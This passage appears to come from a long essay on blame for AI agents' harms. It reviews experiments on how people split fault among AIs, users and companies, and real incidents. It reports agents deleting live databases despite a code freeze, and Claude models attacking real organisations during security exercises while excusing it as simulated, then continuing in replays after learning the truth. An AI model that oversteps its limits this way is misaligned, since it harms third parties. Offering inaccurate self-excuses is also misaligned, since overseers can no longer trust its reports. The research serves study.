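When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, whether it had also chosen the goal made no difference to the blame. In the high-agency story, Brown only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. Participants still gave Brown 49 points of blame, although he hadn't asked for the hacking.

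Carro and Lagnado count results like this as evidence against the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can properly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. They have a point, since participants clearly still blamed the human. But individual ratings of Brown varied widely, so the average of 49 probably combines people who blamed him a lot with people who hardly blamed him at all.

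The role swap shows that people judge a machine more leniently than a person for the same act. Participants gave Brown 94 points for choosing to hack the bank, but gave the AI 74 for the same choice. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, they gave Brown 87 points in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free. A person can refuse an order to rob a bank, so a person who obeys probably shares the aim, whereas an AI system may just be complying. People may not be this lenient in every setting. In earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, people tended to blame self-driving systems more than the humans involved, and a healthcare study found that people judged AI and humans similarly.

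The Replit deletion resembles the medium-agency story because Lemkin gave the agent ordinary work and the agent chose the destructive command. But Lemkin had also forbidden any changes, which makes him look more innocent than Brown. If readers judged the two stories alike, they would blame the agent heavily and the user much less even before reading the agent's explanation.

### Adding a developer and splitting the machine

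The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the medium-agency version, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, and Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. So people can blame an AI system heavily and still blame a careless developer more.

Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study, which had no developer. Adding the developer lowered the causal rating of the user, Brown, from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame from 49.7 to 36.4, but did not significantly lower either rating of the AI. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the machine. Brown's ratings fell only when he had not ordered the crime. In the low-agency version, where he had ordered it, the developer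 knew from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame, but Brown's blame stayed at about 87.

The contrast between the user and the AI is uncertain, because ratings of the AI also dropped by five or six points and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. In the second study, Brown also explained in court that he had wanted money for a political campaign, which the developer story left out. The first study left it out too, so it is a closer comparison. Compared with that study, blame fell by about 9 points for Brown and 10 for the AI, which suggests that adding the developer did not reduce blame for the user in particular. This comparison is also inconclusive, because the first study was small and Brown's shopping trip may have kept his blame up. It is clearer that the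 careless developer drew a great deal of blame.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts instead of adding another person. A language model interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" with the necessary access carried them out. In the medium-agency version, the tool got 79 points of blame and the model 70. Brown got only 28, well below his rating in either the first or the second study. Participants could have given everyone 100, so blaming both parts of the AI did not require them to blame Brown less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts of the machine and so assign less to the human. If so, adding a machine part can also reduce a human's blame, and here it seems to have reduced Brown's more than adding the developer did. When Brown had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI barely changed his blame.

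News reports about PocketOS often split the agent in a similar way, into Cursor and the Claude model inside it. By analogy, a reader might blame PocketOS less after a report that names both than after one that mentions only "an AI". The reader might also blame Cursor a little more than Claude, because Cursor's product sent the command. However, the participants were asked to judge only software, not the companies that make it.

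In all five stories, the developer releases the system to the public and Brown uses it, so there is no separate deployer. People blamed the developer heavily, which gives some reason to expect that they would also blame a company that connected an agent to live data without a backup, but the studies didn't test this.

### Whether people think a machine can deserve blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, included a deployer, which they call the "user". In their first study, a technology firm uses an AI system that rejects a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients need urgent care. Across the three studies, 1,153 participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm or hospital deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

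People blamed both the developer and the deployer heavily in every story. In versions where the patient died while waiting, blame rose more for the hospital than for the developer or the AI. In versions where the system gave a discriminatory reason, such as that the applicant was a woman, blame rose most for the developer, less for the deployer and, across the three studies, hardly at all for the AI. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each company for what it can control, so they blame the developer for how the system decides and the deployer for where it uses the system.

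Some systems gave an ordinary reason for their decision, such as the applicant's lack of experience. Across the three studies, this did not change how much blame anyone received, compared with giving no reason. This is the closest these experiments come to an AI explaining its own actions, and it suggests that an explanation does not automatically protect the company behind the AI. But the AI was justifying a decision, not asking for leniency after admitting a mistake. Lima and colleagues also cite an early study with a different result, in which people blamed users less when the machine explained its mistakes.

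The best predictor of how much someone blamed the AI was whether that person thought it made sense to blame a machine. The researchers sorted participants' written reasons into four groups, which could overlap:

- Some participants pointed to the machine's own part in the decision, with remarks like "the AI made the judgment". They gave the AI about 1.8 points more blame than other participants did.
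- Others rejected the whole idea, writing for instance that "blame cannot be assigned to software". They gave the AI about 1.4 points less.
- A large group wrote that people had programmed the system. They gave the AI about 1 point less and the developer half a point more.
- The rest wrote about how people used or supervised it. They gave the deployer about 0.4 points more and the developer about 0.4 points less.

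Participants in the first group also blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about 0.3 points, and did not blame the deployer any less. Lima and colleagues take this as evidence against the concern that companies will escape blame if people blame their machines.

This finding is evidence that many people blame the machine and the company together. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if something made them blame the machine more, because the researchers did not change anyone's view of machines. A person who has just given the AI a high rating will also naturally write that the AI is to blame, and some people judge everyone more harshly than others do.

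People may also blame a machine for what it did without expecting it to prevent the next accident. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two studies, each with 200 participants, about decisions to grant or deny bail. Participants blamed AI systems and humans similarly for the same task, but gave the humans more responsibility for making sure it went well. In the hospital stories, too, participants gave the developer and the hospital stronger obligations than the AI. A customer could therefore put much of the blame for a deletion on the agent and still insist that the company should have kept backups.

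### What the machine knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, studied blame using a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. The pollution either makes many local people ill during a dry season or harms nobody because heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 versions.

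Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. After allowing for the other factors, it explained about 22% of the variation, whereas the kind of agent explained about 4%. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot as readily as to the employee. They might have meant this loosely, so Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but participants did not prefer it for the robot.

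Participants generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company, most clearly when people fell ill. They blamed even the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually get more blame when the outcome is worse. They favour the explanation that when someone has suffered, people want to hold a human responsible and so blame the robot less. If that is right, a serious accident would draw attention to the companies involved.

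This effect should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It only just reached statistical significance (p = .047) in a study with many comparisons, and it was not significant when the robot did not know about the pollution. Lima and colleagues found the opposite in their hospital stories, where the AI got somewhat more blame if the patient died. The two results may be compatible, because Lima and colleagues' participants could blame the developer and the hospital on separate scales. Stuart and Kneer's participants rated only Jarvis, so those who thought a human was at fault could express this only by giving the robot a lower score.

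The finding about knowledge is much stronger. The Replit agent said it panicked, but it also admitted ignoring the code freeze, which implies that it knew about the freeze. If people judge coding agents as they judged Jarvis, "the freeze order was not in my instructions" should reduce blame more than "I panicked", provided that they believe it.

### Whether seeing a mind in the machine relieves the humans

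In psychology, mind perception is the extent to which people credit something with agency, such as planning and self-control, and with experience, such as pain and fear. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes two earlier studies which suggest that people place more blame on robots that seem to have minds. In one, people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In the other, they gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

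Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, predicted that when people blame a machine more, they might blame the people behind it less. The first of Joo's three studies was correlational and used stories inspired by real moral violations, and the other two were experiments. They showed that people who perceive a mind in an AI system are more likely to blame it. Joo also explored whether they blame the humans less, especially the company, and Carro and Lagnado summarise the result as a reduction in human accountability. Joo warns that companies could misuse AI as a scapegoat.

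This seems to contradict Lima and colleagues, whose participants blamed the developer slightly more when they thought the machine blameworthy, but both findings could be true. If strict participants give the AI and the developer 5 points of blame each, and lenient participants give them 2 each, then people who blame the AI more also blame the developer more. If a description of the AI's feelings then takes one point off everyone's rating of the developer, the strict participants still blame both parties more than the lenient ones do, even though the developer gets less blame than before. A comparison of strict and lenient people would miss this effect, but an experiment that changes how much mind people see in the AI can detect it.

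Joo's results might suggest that journalists help companies whenever they write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this kind of wording. They gave American participants seven or eight pages of real articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Another read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The researchers edited the rest of the articles in the same way.

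Before and after reading, 815 participants considered short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies. They ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. The participant count excludes people who failed a reading test.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data would be under two hypotheses. The first hypothesis here was that the wording made no difference. The second was that it made some difference, with small differences more likely than large ones. A factor of 6 for "no difference" means that the observed data are six times as probable if the wording does nothing. By the convention that Hou and colleagues follow, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong, while anything between a third and 3 is inconclusive. These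 are the factors in favour of no difference:

| Whose responsibility | Both topics together | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 6.67 | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 1.55 (inconclusive) |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 4.33 |

When the two topics are combined, all three results favour no effect. A reader who started out 50% confident that the wording made no difference to these rankings should end up about 87% confident. For language models alone, which are closer to coding agents, the evidence is inconclusive for the user and the AI system. For recommendation systems, it is inconclusive only for the user.

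The answer also depends on how large an effect one expected. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each topic, assuming that any effect would be about half as large, all six results on responsibility became inconclusive. The study therefore suggests that a large immediate shift is unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Hou and colleagues note that a small effect could matter if millions of people read such articles for years.

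People's ideas about responsibility may be harder to shift with general reading than some of their other views about AI, whatever words the writer uses. A fifth group read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI, partly to check that a single reading session can change people's views. The articles changed their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing. But the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked the user or the developer, and was inconclusive for the AI system.

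The rankings can't show whether blame moved from a deployer to a developer, because the two shared a single option. Participants also all read the same wording in the cases they judged. The human verbs appeared in background articles, not in the description of the accident, where they might have more effect.

### What these results suggest about "I panicked"

None of these studies included an agent's excuse, so any prediction about how an excuse affects blame is an inference. Joo studied how much mind people see in an AI system, Hou and colleagues changed a writer's verbs, and Lemkin read a first-person plea about a particular deletion. These three things could easily affect blame differently.

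Joo's findings suggest that "I panicked" should increase blame of the agent and reduce blame of the company if the reader believes that the agent has a mind, which many readers won't. Panic is a feeling, so the plea implies that the agent has experience, but it also implies that the agent lost self-control, which belongs to agency. These two implications may have opposite effects on blame. A reader who blames machines for what they seem able to control might blame a panicking agent less than a calm one.

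The wording study suggests a smaller effect, or none. If seven pages of human verbs barely change how people rank responsibility, a headline that says an agent "panicked" probably won't change it much either. However, "panicked" might have more effect because it is unusual enough to stand out, while people are so used to reading that software "learns" or "decides" that they may not notice those verbs. "Panicked" also offers a cause for the act that the reader is judging.

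A first-person plea differs from both because the reader can treat it as testimony. Whether or not the agent panicked, the plea confirms that it chose the command itself and was not following an order. In the bank stories, the user received 87 points of blame when the agent followed an order and 50 when it made the choice itself. So a user who had actually told the agent to clear the table would be blamed much less if people believed the plea. Lemkin would benefit little, since everyone already knew that he had forbidden changes.

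The companies seem likely to gain less than the user when an agent stresses that the harmful action was its own choice. In the bank stories, blame of the careless developer stayed near 80 whether or not the AI had chosen the crime, and people may treat a careless deployer the same way. If they do, such a plea would have helped Replit little, because Replit had connected its agent to a live database. PocketOS was the user and probably also the deployer, so the plea could have made the task it set look innocent without excusing it for leaving a token within the agent's reach.

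## Where blame goes when the AI cannot be held liable

Participants in the bank stories blamed the AI system heavily, but the customers could not recover their money from it. An AI system owns nothing, and nobody can sue it because American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, does not recognise it as a legal person. Any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

Leibo and colleagues would change this for some AI systems. They suggest that a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software, much as it can seize a ship. But they mainly mean agents whose owners can't be found, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Lemkin and Crane knew which companies to complain to, and in cases like theirs, the agent's share of the blame could pass to several parties.

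### Gaps and crumple zones

Perhaps nobody should take over the agent's share of the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. A responsibility gap arises when, as here, a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over its action to be justly held responsible.

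Coding agents fit this description only in part. Nobody at Replit chose the command that emptied Lemkin's database, but the company decided to let the agent reach live data. Matthias acknowledged in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers, but added that there may be no safer machine to sell. Replit did have a safer option, since it announced separate databases two days after Lemkin found the data gone.

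In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher thought that the law could deal with unpaid losses fairly easily, for example through insurance funds or strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless. He was more worried about punishment, because people who are harmed want to find a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, and a robot lacks the moral capacities to be one. Its makers may not qualify either, since Danaher thinks this kind of blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. The retribution gap is the mismatch between people's wish for a culprit and the lack of anyone who fits. A company could therefore pay for every lost record, and its customers could still feel that nobody had answered for the deletion.

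Danaher warned that people might fill this gap with scapegoats. The public might punish programmers who do not deserve it, or a manufacturer might design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. An agent that writes about its panic could attract such blame, whether or not anyone designed it to. But Danaher also cited a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was trying to do. An agent that explains itself might therefore make a poor scapegoat.

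People can also blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technological system. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps because of misleading instrument readings about the water level. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features were off, but the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

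Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer. An agent's statement comes much earlier, before anyone has checked the logs. However, Elish describes cases where the technology seems faultless and the human seems to have failed, whereas an agent that confesses describes itself as the faulty part. A crumple zone could still form later, when people realise that the agent can't pay and look for someone who can.

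Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI accidents leave too many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the parents an explanation. By the same test, the engineers, testers, interface designers and users of a self-driving vehicle may all be answerable when it kills someone.

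This seems to describe the software cases better than a gap does, since several companies plainly owed Lemkin and Crane an explanation. But someone can be answerable without being to blame. Kiener's lorry driver, for example, can clear himself of blame by showing that he was careful. Danaher could therefore agree with Kiener and still think that nobody deserves punishment. When many people are answerable, it is also hard to say how much each should answer for. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

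### A mock jury that loses the option to blame the AI

Jurors in a real case cannot assign blame to the AI because it does not appear on the verdict form. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026), Tin Trung Nguyen and four colleagues let people blame an AI system and then took that option away. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

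The 199 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than most juries. Each read two of four stories, which gave 398 sets of answers. In every story, someone loses $100,000 and sues both Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ, and the person who used the system.

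| Story | What happens | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with GenAIZ. A scammer plays one to her husband, who panics and sends money. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores GenAIZ's warning to see a doctor and also follows a friend's advice to fast. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel. Z Inc. trains GenAIZ on it, and other users extract long passages. | 39.6% |
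| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website. It deletes files from a server he shares with a shop owner, who has no backup. | 37.1% |

Participants first learned a simple test of legal fault. Someone is at fault if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. They then went through three phases:

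1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

In the first phase, 36.3% of participants (95% confidence interval 29.5% to 42.6%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Participants blamed it in 24.9% of all answers. The rate for the data loss was well above that average, and the rate for the leaked manuscript was slightly higher still. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote those two stories so that the deployer helped to cause the harm, which it did not in the other two. The higher rate for the data loss therefore doesn't show that people are especially ready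 to blame an AI system for deleting things.

Most participants gave the AI no fault, unlike those who read the bank stories. The lesson on legal fault may explain part of the difference. The format may also have contributed, since participants had to take any points they gave the AI away from someone else.

Some participants who blamed the AI treated it as separate from its maker. One gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the data loss because it deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". This participant saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately, which is the outcome critics of deployers fear. Another gave GenAIZ 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

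### Two measures of blame leakage

When people can't assign blame to the AI, they have to divide its share among the deployer, the user and the victim, because those three shares must add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when some of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured it in two ways.

Absolute leakage starts from the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. Let V, D and U be the percentages for the victim, deployer and user, let the small numbers 1 and 2 stand for the phase, and let *a* be the AI's share in the first phase. Then:

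absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

If the deployer's share rises by exactly *a*, nothing has leaked.

Proportional leakage starts from the assumption that all three shares should grow in proportion. The benchmark for each party is its first share multiplied by 100 / (100 − *a*), and leakage is whatever the victim and user get beyond their benchmarks:

proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁ / (100 − *a*)] + [U₂ − 100U₁ / (100 − *a*)]

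Three participants (P167, P099 and P033) gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript but very different second answers. They first assigned 10 to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The absolute benchmark is therefore 10 for the victim, 55 for the deployer and 35 for the user, and the proportional benchmark is about 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
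|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | about 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 scaled up everyone else's share, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P033 lowered the deployer's share by 10 points on learning that the AI could not bear fault, and moved those points and the AI's 15 to the victim and the user.

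Of the 97 usable answers that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The blame went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage could be measured in 95 of the 97 answers, and 26 (27%) showed it. The other two had given the AI all the fault, so no one else had a share to scale up.

Much of the difference between 73% and 27% comes from arithmetic. A participant who scales up the other three parties' blame in proportion to cover the AI's share will show absolute leakage if she had already assigned any to the victim or user. In the example, the victim and user held 45 of the 85 points that did not go to the AI, so scaling up gives them 45/85, or 53%, of the AI's share. The 73% therefore includes people who may never have meant to spare the deployer.

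Absolute leakage is the right measure for someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee's carelessness at work. Proportional leakage suits someone who sees the AI as a bankrupt defendant, whose share the others must cover in proportion to their own fault. Neither view seems right for every story. In the data-loss story, Z Inc. could easily have made GenAIZ ask before deleting files, which is a good reason to give it the AI's share. In the fake-kidnapping story, nobody knows whether GenAIZ made the recording that the scammer used, and the fan who shared all the recordings looks more blameworthy than Z Inc. About 25 of the 97 answers came from the two stories in which Z Inc. did not contribute to the harm, and in those stories it may be correct to blame the user or the victim.

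Both percentages are shares of answers, so a small leak counts as much as a large one. They also exclude everyone who never blamed the AI. Among all 389 usable answers, about 18% showed absolute leakage and 7% showed proportional leakage. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still available to blame, so some people may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered.

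### Minds and duties

At the end, participants rated how well the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves (agency) and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure (experience). These ratings hardly predicted how much fault they had assigned to GenAIZ. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither differed clearly from zero. Joo found that people who see a mind in an AI system blame it more. Both findings could be right, because Nguyen and colleagues ruled out only a moderate or strong relationship and asked about familiar AI systems rather than GenAIZ. Two-thirds of their participants gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, so it would probably have been hard to convince them that an agent had panicked.

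Participants' views about duty and capacity better predicted how they divided fault among the victim, deployer and user. For most parties, participants had said whether that party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties both caused harm by accident, the Path Model predicts more fault for the one with more of the duty and capacity to prevent it. In the second phase, that party got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting equal shares. When participants gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. These results suggest that a deployer gains more from persuading people that it could not have prevented the harm than from having an agent that seems to feel.

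### What the percentages cost

Under the simplest American rules, a victim's compensation falls by the victim's own share of fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. For the author's $100,000 loss, Z Inc. would owe $55,000 under P167's second answer, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's. If the editor had no money, the author would get nothing beyond Z Inc.'s share.

Under joint and several liability, by contrast, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. Z Inc. might have to pay $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. It would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

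One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company if they knew that 1% of the fault would make it liable for the whole award. The third phase tested this, along with three other rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to the payment. One makes a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches 51%. Another denies the victim any compensation if the victim bears any fault, and the last does so if the victim's share is at least half.

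Participants crossed these thresholds in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) after learning one of the four rules, and in only 3 of 131 (2.3%) after learning just the simplest rules. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the proportion of final answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6).

The few people who crossed a threshold and explained why did not acknowledge how the change affected the compensation. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive something, and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming it had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which is not in the story. These cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that people who want a certain result can find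 a fact to support it, and an agent's statement would give them another fact to use.

### Deployers, and an agent that offers no excuse

In the data-loss story, the narrator, rather than GenAIZ, explains the deletion. The shared server was full, and GenAIZ "assumed" that order data more than a week old was irrelevant because customers' delivery complaints have to be resolved within two days. It then deleted the data without asking. Nobody questions GenAIZ afterwards, and it doesn't confess, apologise or claim to have panicked. The PocketOS agent similarly said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system. But the story's explanation came from a narrator, whom participants had no reason to doubt, and because they all read the same text, the experiment can't show how the explanation affected blame.

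The story also separates roles that overlapped in the real incidents. Lemkin was both user and victim, so blame shifted to either role would have fallen on him. PocketOS was the user, the victim and probably the deployer, so the experiment's results apply less well to its position. Like PocketOS, the shop owner had no recent backup, and he had ignored two emails recommending one. Once the AI was excluded, participants gave him an average of 41% of the fault for losing his own data.

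The experiment gives modest support to the worry that deployers escape blame. Some people pass an AI's blame to the user or the victim when they could pass it to the company, and P033 even reduced the company's own share. But participants judged each case from a short summary, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, any of which could change the result. For example, a lawyer for the shop owner would presumably spend much of the trial on the missing request for permission.

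An AI's excuse could affect the deployer's share of blame both when people first decide how much to blame the AI and when they learn that it can't bear fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror would otherwise assign 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. "I panicked" leads her to move 10 points from the deployer to the AI, leaving the deployer with 30% and the AI with 25%. If she later gives the AI's whole share to the deployer, the deployer ends up with 55%, the same as without the excuse. If she instead raises everyone else's share in proportion, the deployer ends up with 40%, compared with about 47% without the excuse.

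## How companies judge and use their agents' excuses

The mock jurors had to rely on the account of the data loss they were given. The companies behind an agent usually have the transcript and access to the model, so they can check an excuse before anyone relies on it. They also choose which explanation to give the public, and they can choose one they have not checked.

### "I thought it was not real"

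In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag security exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of the test environment, which an outside firm called Irregular had built, gave them access. Anthropic was the models' developer and user, and at least partly their deployer.

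The models had an obvious excuse, because most of them had described their targets as simulated or as part of the exercise. An engineer who wipes a live database because she thinks it is a test copy makes a similar mistake. Such an excuse should greatly reduce blame, since Stuart and Kneer found that knowledge affected blame more than anything else they varied. Anthropic had also helped cause the mistake by giving the models false information.

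Anthropic at first accepted Claude's excuse that it had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 got into a real security company's database. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from that session on its own, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning only three times, or about 1% of the time. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't. In the Path Model's terms,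 it had the capacity to avoid the mistake.

The timing also counted against the excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of answers. Later the figure fell to almost zero, even though the evidence had kept growing. People usually give up honest mistakes as they learn more.

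When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A model that sees even a small chance of real harm ought to stop rather than revise its estimate.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and counted both as misalignment, meaning behavior its developer did not intend. It did not find that the model had knowingly lied. Readings of the model's activations hinted at unspoken doubts, but Anthropic treats those readings as weak evidence. Anthropic did not measure blame, so its assessment doesn't show whether the excuse made anyone more forgiving of the model or the company.

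### Replaying the act without the excuse

An excuse of mistaken belief implies that the agent would not have done the harm if it had known the truth. Researchers can test this by rerunning the model from a saved transcript with one thing changed, which a manager can't do with a human engineer's mistake.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls these conditions "deliberately permissive". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it targeted a real software project and its maintainer, whom it called a "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm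 resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator with no internet access answered the model's commands, so the replay could not hurt anyone. They also asked the model directly whether attacking would do harm.

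After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, but the clarifications plainly did not stop the model, as they should have if its excuse were true. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in three of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped it, even though clarifying that the attack would harm a real person had not.

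Anthropic's replays of its earlier incident gave more mixed results. Given stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A line just before the decision explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

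The difference may be due to where the information appeared. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time if three more turns followed. AISI put its clarifications in a summary and let the model work for up to 50 turns. Mythos 5 seems to take a plain fact into account briefly and then carry on with what it was doing, which is quite different from not knowing the fact.

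Claude Opus 4.7 had a different excuse. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, partly because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company, changing what it saw:

| What Opus 4.7 saw | Replays in which it engaged with the company's systems |
|---|---|
| The original transcript | 69% |
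| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

If an agent acts at rate *p* when the claimed condition holds and at rate *q* when researchers remove it, the condition accounts for (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the behaviour. The notice removed about two-thirds of Opus 4.7's activity, (69 − 23)/69, and almost all of what remained was reading. The operator's note removed all of it. So "I thought I was allowed" refers to a condition that did affect the model's behaviour. In AISI's replay of Mythos 5, *p* and *q* were the same, so the condition claimed in "I thought it was not real" accounts for none of the behaviour.

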